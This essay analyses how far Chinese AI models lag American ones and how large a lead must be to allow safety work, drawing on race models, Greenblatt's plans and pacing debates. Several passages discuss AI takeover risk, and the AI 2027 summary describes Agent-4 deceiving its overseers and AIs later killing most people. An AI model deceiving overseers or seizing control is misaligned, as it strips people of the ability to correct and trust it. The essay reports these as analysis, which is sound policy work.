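Between the United States and China, the compute ratio implied a longer lag than Chinese models showed. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, a ratio of 10 to 1 equals a lag of 10 months, which is three or four months too long. A ratio of 16 to 1 equals just over 12 months. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress used the 16 to 1 ratio for training compute and arrived at 13 months, twice the lead of about 6.5 months that it observed.

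The institute attributes the missing half of the lag to distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives almost the same numbers: China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It attributes the difference to all spillovers from American work, including distillation, and compares them to the slipstream that helps a cyclist riding behind another.

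The second explanation is safer, because the missing months also include any error in the calculation. With the AI Futures Project's ratio of 5 to 1, the formula gives seven months, which leaves no missing months to attribute to distillation. A compute ratio can therefore be chosen to fit the observed lag, but only once the lag is known.

The training runs of individual models show the same pattern. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. DeepSeek came within a point of GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would have reduced the compute needed only to a little under half over that time. DeepSeek had some other advantage, whether its own good research or what it learned from the leaders.

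Among American laboratories, compute matched the observed gaps better. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had at most 1.7 times as many chips as Anthropic, which converts to a lead of a little over two months. Anthropic was actually 1.4 to 2.8 months behind. OpenAI had 2.4 to 2.8 times as many chips as xAI, which converts to a lead of about four to four and a half months, and xAI was actually 4.8 to 6.7 months behind.

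This match rests on only one date and two pairs of companies, so it could be luck. By June Anthropic had taken the lead, though it had probably not overtaken OpenAI in chips. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which would narrow a ratio of 1.7 only slowly. These figures may fit better partly because they compare individual laboratories, while the ratios for China mostly compare whole countries.

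Conditions for China are now changing in ways that could properly test the measure. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. It says these constraints, together with stronger defences against distillation, could widen the lag to as much as nine months. If the lag does grow, that will be much stronger evidence than any ratio could provide that chips and copying explain it.

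### Will Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level on time?

The table gives scaling01's July 2026 forecasts of when Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview. They include separate dates for two companies:

| Forecast for | Central date | 90% range | Best score on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China as a whole | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |
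| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 152.0 (GLM-5.2) |

No Chinese model had reached 161 by 1 September. Kimi K3 was 3.7 points short, and the top of its 90% interval was 159.7. The two strongest Chinese models of August, Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (155.2), scored lower than Kimi K3. The forecast that China would not reach 161 before late December has held so far, but its main window has not started.

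The newer scores barely change the central date. Twelve Chinese models set a national record between R1 and Kimi K3. A straight line through their September scores rises by 10.7 points a year and reaches 161 on about 5 March 2027, two days before scaling01's date.

The score that Chinese models need to match has probably risen, however. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 entered the index at 161, and in July scaling01 gave the model's score as 160. By September it was 162.5. If Mythos Preview's estimated score rose by the same 1.5 to 2.5 points, Chinese models would need about 163 on the new scale. The straight line reaches that score between late April and late May 2027, which is still inside the forecast range but close to its end.

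The seven-month rule gives a much earlier date, 7 November 2026, but it doesn't account for how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend at release. On the September scale, Epoch's trend line was at about 159.5 in early April, so a model at 163 was three months early. Adding those months moves the date to early February 2027, between the two other estimates. A lag measured from a typical release is therefore a poor guide to how soon a rival will match an unusually large jump.

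The company forecasts look less likely to come true. At its July pace of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would go from Kimi K3's score to 163 in mid-December 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored poorly on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a bad sign. Z.ai needed to gain nine points in six and a half months to reach even the old target, and it has reportedly had to delay its releases.

### The measures compared

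| Measure | Stable over time? | Do evaluators agree? | Hard to tune for? | Did it predict the next catch-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in months, from a broad index | Fairly, since early 2025 | Within about two months | Partly | Yes, with errors of up to 2.4 months |
| Gap in ECI points | No, but its average over months is | Only on the same index | Partly | Only with the frontier's pace added |
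| Artificial Analysis points | No, because the tests change | No | Partly | Poorly so far |
| Percentage gap | No | No | Depends on the ranking behind it | It gives no date |
| Compute ratio | Unclear, since methods of counting differ | No, from 3 to 1 up to 49 to 1 | Yes | Too long for China, about right for two American laboratories |

The table has no row for deployment because nobody has published a comparable series covering the period since 2023. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, but a single figure can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

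The lag in months has matched the catch-up well, but only over a short record. Only a dozen Chinese releases determine the series since R1, and one delayed model can change a year's average by weeks. Epoch also revises old scores, so estimates of how long China took to match GPT-4 vary between 14, 15 and 18 months. All the figures use release dates, so they don't account for models that either side had not yet released.

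The largest gap in the evidence is how the lag would change once AI does much of the AI research. Anthropic's models led less than 1% of its research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, so almost the whole record comes from a time when people did most of this work. The lag held at seven months under those conditions. It could lengthen if only the leader has the chips to run many AI researchers, or shrink if followers can rent AI researchers that are just as good.

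## How large must a lead be to change what happens?

America leads China by seven months on average, and whether that is a large lead depends on what the leader uses it for. It would be long enough for the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example, but not for a two-year programme. A leader that wants to dictate terms to its rivals needs to be far more capable than they are, however many months ahead that requires it to be.

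### A race in which teams can skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the first of these uses, trading some of a lead for safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

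Skipping all precautions therefore helps a team as much as one extra unit of capability. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A weak team can easily win by being reckless if μ is small, but recklessness helps little if μ is large.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

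Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so:

Leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that skipping all precautions saves a team six months. A leader three months ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 takes half the possible precautions and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. It would need a six-month lead to be completely safe. If the rival's enmity were 0.5, three months would be enough. A scenario writer therefore can't judge whether a lead is large without specifying how much time precautions take and how much the rivals mind losing.

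The next table gives the chance of disaster, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for three states of knowledge.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

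In the top row, more knowledge makes a disaster more likely. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, have little reason to cut safety, because a small cut rarely decides the race. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close, even if both are strong. Lower enmity can reverse the order of the last two cases, as the third row shows.

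By this reasoning, published estimates of a narrow lead could make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their simplified model assumes that teams choose once, can't copy one another, and know exactly how risky it is to skip precautions. Real developers disagree about that risk, and one that thinks the risk is small may skip precautions even with a long lead.

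### Ten years, nine months or nothing

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much time there is for safety work. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Greenblatt also adds a Plan E for the worst case.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
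| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none, and limited compute |
| E | Nobody | None |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The plans also differ in how seriously governments and companies take the problem, so the ten extra years of lead don't explain all of the difference in risk.

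Given the measured leads, even Plan C looks hard for a single company. At the end of 2025 Google was at most 1.4 months behind OpenAI, and by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were level. America's seven-month lead over China is within Plan C's range, but the leading American companies could use it only by slowing down together. Plan B needs at least a year, so the US government would have to lengthen the American lead, slow China down, or accept losing first place.

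### What a slowdown costs

If a leader stops completely and the follower keeps going at the leader's old pace, the lead shrinks by one month every month. The backward-looking lag does not shrink with it. Suppose the leader stops when it is six months ahead. Three months later, the follower has reached the level the leader had three months before stopping. The leader was at that level six months ago, so the lag is still six months, although the follower needs only three more months to catch up.

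During a slowdown it is better to count the progress the follower still has to make, in months at the leader's old pace:

Lead left = starting lead − (follower's speed − leader's speed) × months elapsed

A six-month lead lasts six months if the leader stops and twelve if it works at half its old speed. Either way, the leader delays its own progress by six months in total, but working at half speed gives safety researchers longer with each new model before the next one arrives.

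The last two columns of the table add spillovers, using the earlier example in which the follower's own research runs at half the leader's old speed.

| Leader's speed | Lead left after 6 months, follower keeps the old pace | Time until it is gone | Lead left after 6 months, follower relies on spillovers | Time until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | None | 6 months | 1.3 months | 8.3 months |
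| Half speed | 3 months | 12 months | 3.6 months | Never, but it shrinks towards zero |
| Three-quarter speed | 4.5 months | 24 months | 4.8 months | Never, it settles at 3 months |

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. It considers limits on compute and on automated research, either of which would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, halving the compute in a training run sets a developer back only about three months. The delay would be longer if the developer also had to halve its experiments.

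The other policy is to hold finished models back for longer before release. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would get their material for distillation six months later, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Testers would have more time, but dangerous systems would arrive just as soon because research inside the American companies wouldn't slow.

"Slowdown" can also mean progress that is slower than it would otherwise become. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. If AI would otherwise raise the leader's pace to ten times today's, and the leader held it to three times, a follower still moving at today's pace would keep falling behind. The lead would be at risk only once the follower's own AI sped up its research as much.

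### One lead, two votes

In *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees OpenBrain must decide in October 2027 whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be working against the company. DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down in one ending and 6 to 4 to carry on in the other. The same two-month lead is the main argument against slowing down in both endings, so it can't explain why the votes differ. In the slowdown ending, public anger and the members' own fear of the AI tip the vote.

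In that ending, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor but weaker, speeding up research 20-fold compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December, about two months after the vote, OpenBrain has used up its two-month lead.

OpenBrain then uses compute to regain the lead. The President forces the trailing American companies to sell it most of their chips, which gives it five times as much compute as DeepCent. By February 2028, its newest model speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also help by slowing the Chinese project by 40%. The months OpenBrain was ahead gave it time for the safety work, and the added compute let it use that time without losing the race. If it had been only two months ahead, with no spare chips to seize, it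 could have lost first place permanently after the same vote.

In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, its lead grows to three months and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The lead is a reason to continue both in October, when it is too short to risk, and a few weeks later, when it is longer. The AIs eventually kill almost everyone.

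The race ending describes a way of thinking that would rule out a pause whatever the size of the lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending first because it seemed more plausible to them, but it is fiction and isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote.

### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he isn't asking for a halt. He runs Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring model at the start of the month the piece was published. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make AI safer.

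He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. He also insists that China must not take the lead and wants tighter controls on chips and distillation.

Amodei's figure of a year or two is longer than the American lead. If Chinese developers kept up their old pace, a one-year delay would turn a seven-month American lead into a five-month deficit. If they rely on spillovers as much as the follower in the table, America would stay ahead, but only just. A leader that started six months ahead and worked at half speed for two years would delay its progress by a year and still be just under a month ahead. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from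 America. Amodei's figure also matches the 12 to 24 months by which America leads in Anthropic's favourable scenario. A lead that long would cover the whole delay.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he responds to Amodei's second essay on the subject. That essay includes a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lifland believes that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small and that America's lead is nowhere near that long.

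He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have America resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In his view, extending the lead from seven months to fourteen would help with this fallback but wouldn't remove the need for a deal.

### Is a longer lead safer?

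Anthropic argues for a long lead on the grounds that companies in a close race test less. The race model supports this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead over the second team. The model also supports reducing enmity between teams, because halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead.

The AI Futures Project worries about how a long lead affects everyone else. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China fears that America's compute advantage will become impossible to overcome, and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Inside the American project, a few people fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world. The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids both dangers by keeping the two countries level. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a decade spent making AI safe and spreading its power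 widely.

Making the developers equally capable would be a bad idea if the race continued. In the race model, two hostile teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions, because neither has a lead (Δ is zero). Plan A depends on both governments enforcing a ceiling, which removes the reward for cutting corners. If inspectors couldn't enforce it, the plan would have created the most dangerous race in the model. The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that it works only if the leader uses its lead for safety and the follower accepts being far behind.

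In *The Race to What?*, a critical response to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a slightly better model wouldn't be enough, a lead of some months is less useful for coercion than Anthropic's critics fear, and China has less reason to attack over it. The danger of a violent response is greatest when both sides believe the lead will soon be decisive. This is much closer to the situation in *AI 2027* in early 2028 than to a seven-month lead in 2026.

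### Do leaders spend their lead on caution?

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 even though it had no clear lead over Anthropic. For example, it paused some of Astra's training and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company will therefore sometimes slow down even in a close race, which counts against the simplest reading of the race model. But these measures followed break-ins or alarming test results, and the known delays lasted only weeks. They also put OpenAI at little risk of being overtaken by Google, xAI or the best Chinese developer, which were all about six months behind.

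Anthropic and OpenAI could both have used several months of that six-month margin to slow down, but each would have had to trust the other to do the same. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, which gives investors a strong reason to oppose any delay.

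Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's September essay won the support of his main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI also promised to let in outside evaluators. President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

His refusal suggests that a government can have a lead of half a year or more and still not want to give up any of it. It doesn't show that he would refuse with a lead of two years, although his stated reason applies to a lead of any length. The laboratories' support is weak evidence that a leader would give up some of its lead, because admitting evaluators takes a company little time. A company that stopped for several months with no incident to force it would be a much better test, and OpenAI's pauses were nothing like that.
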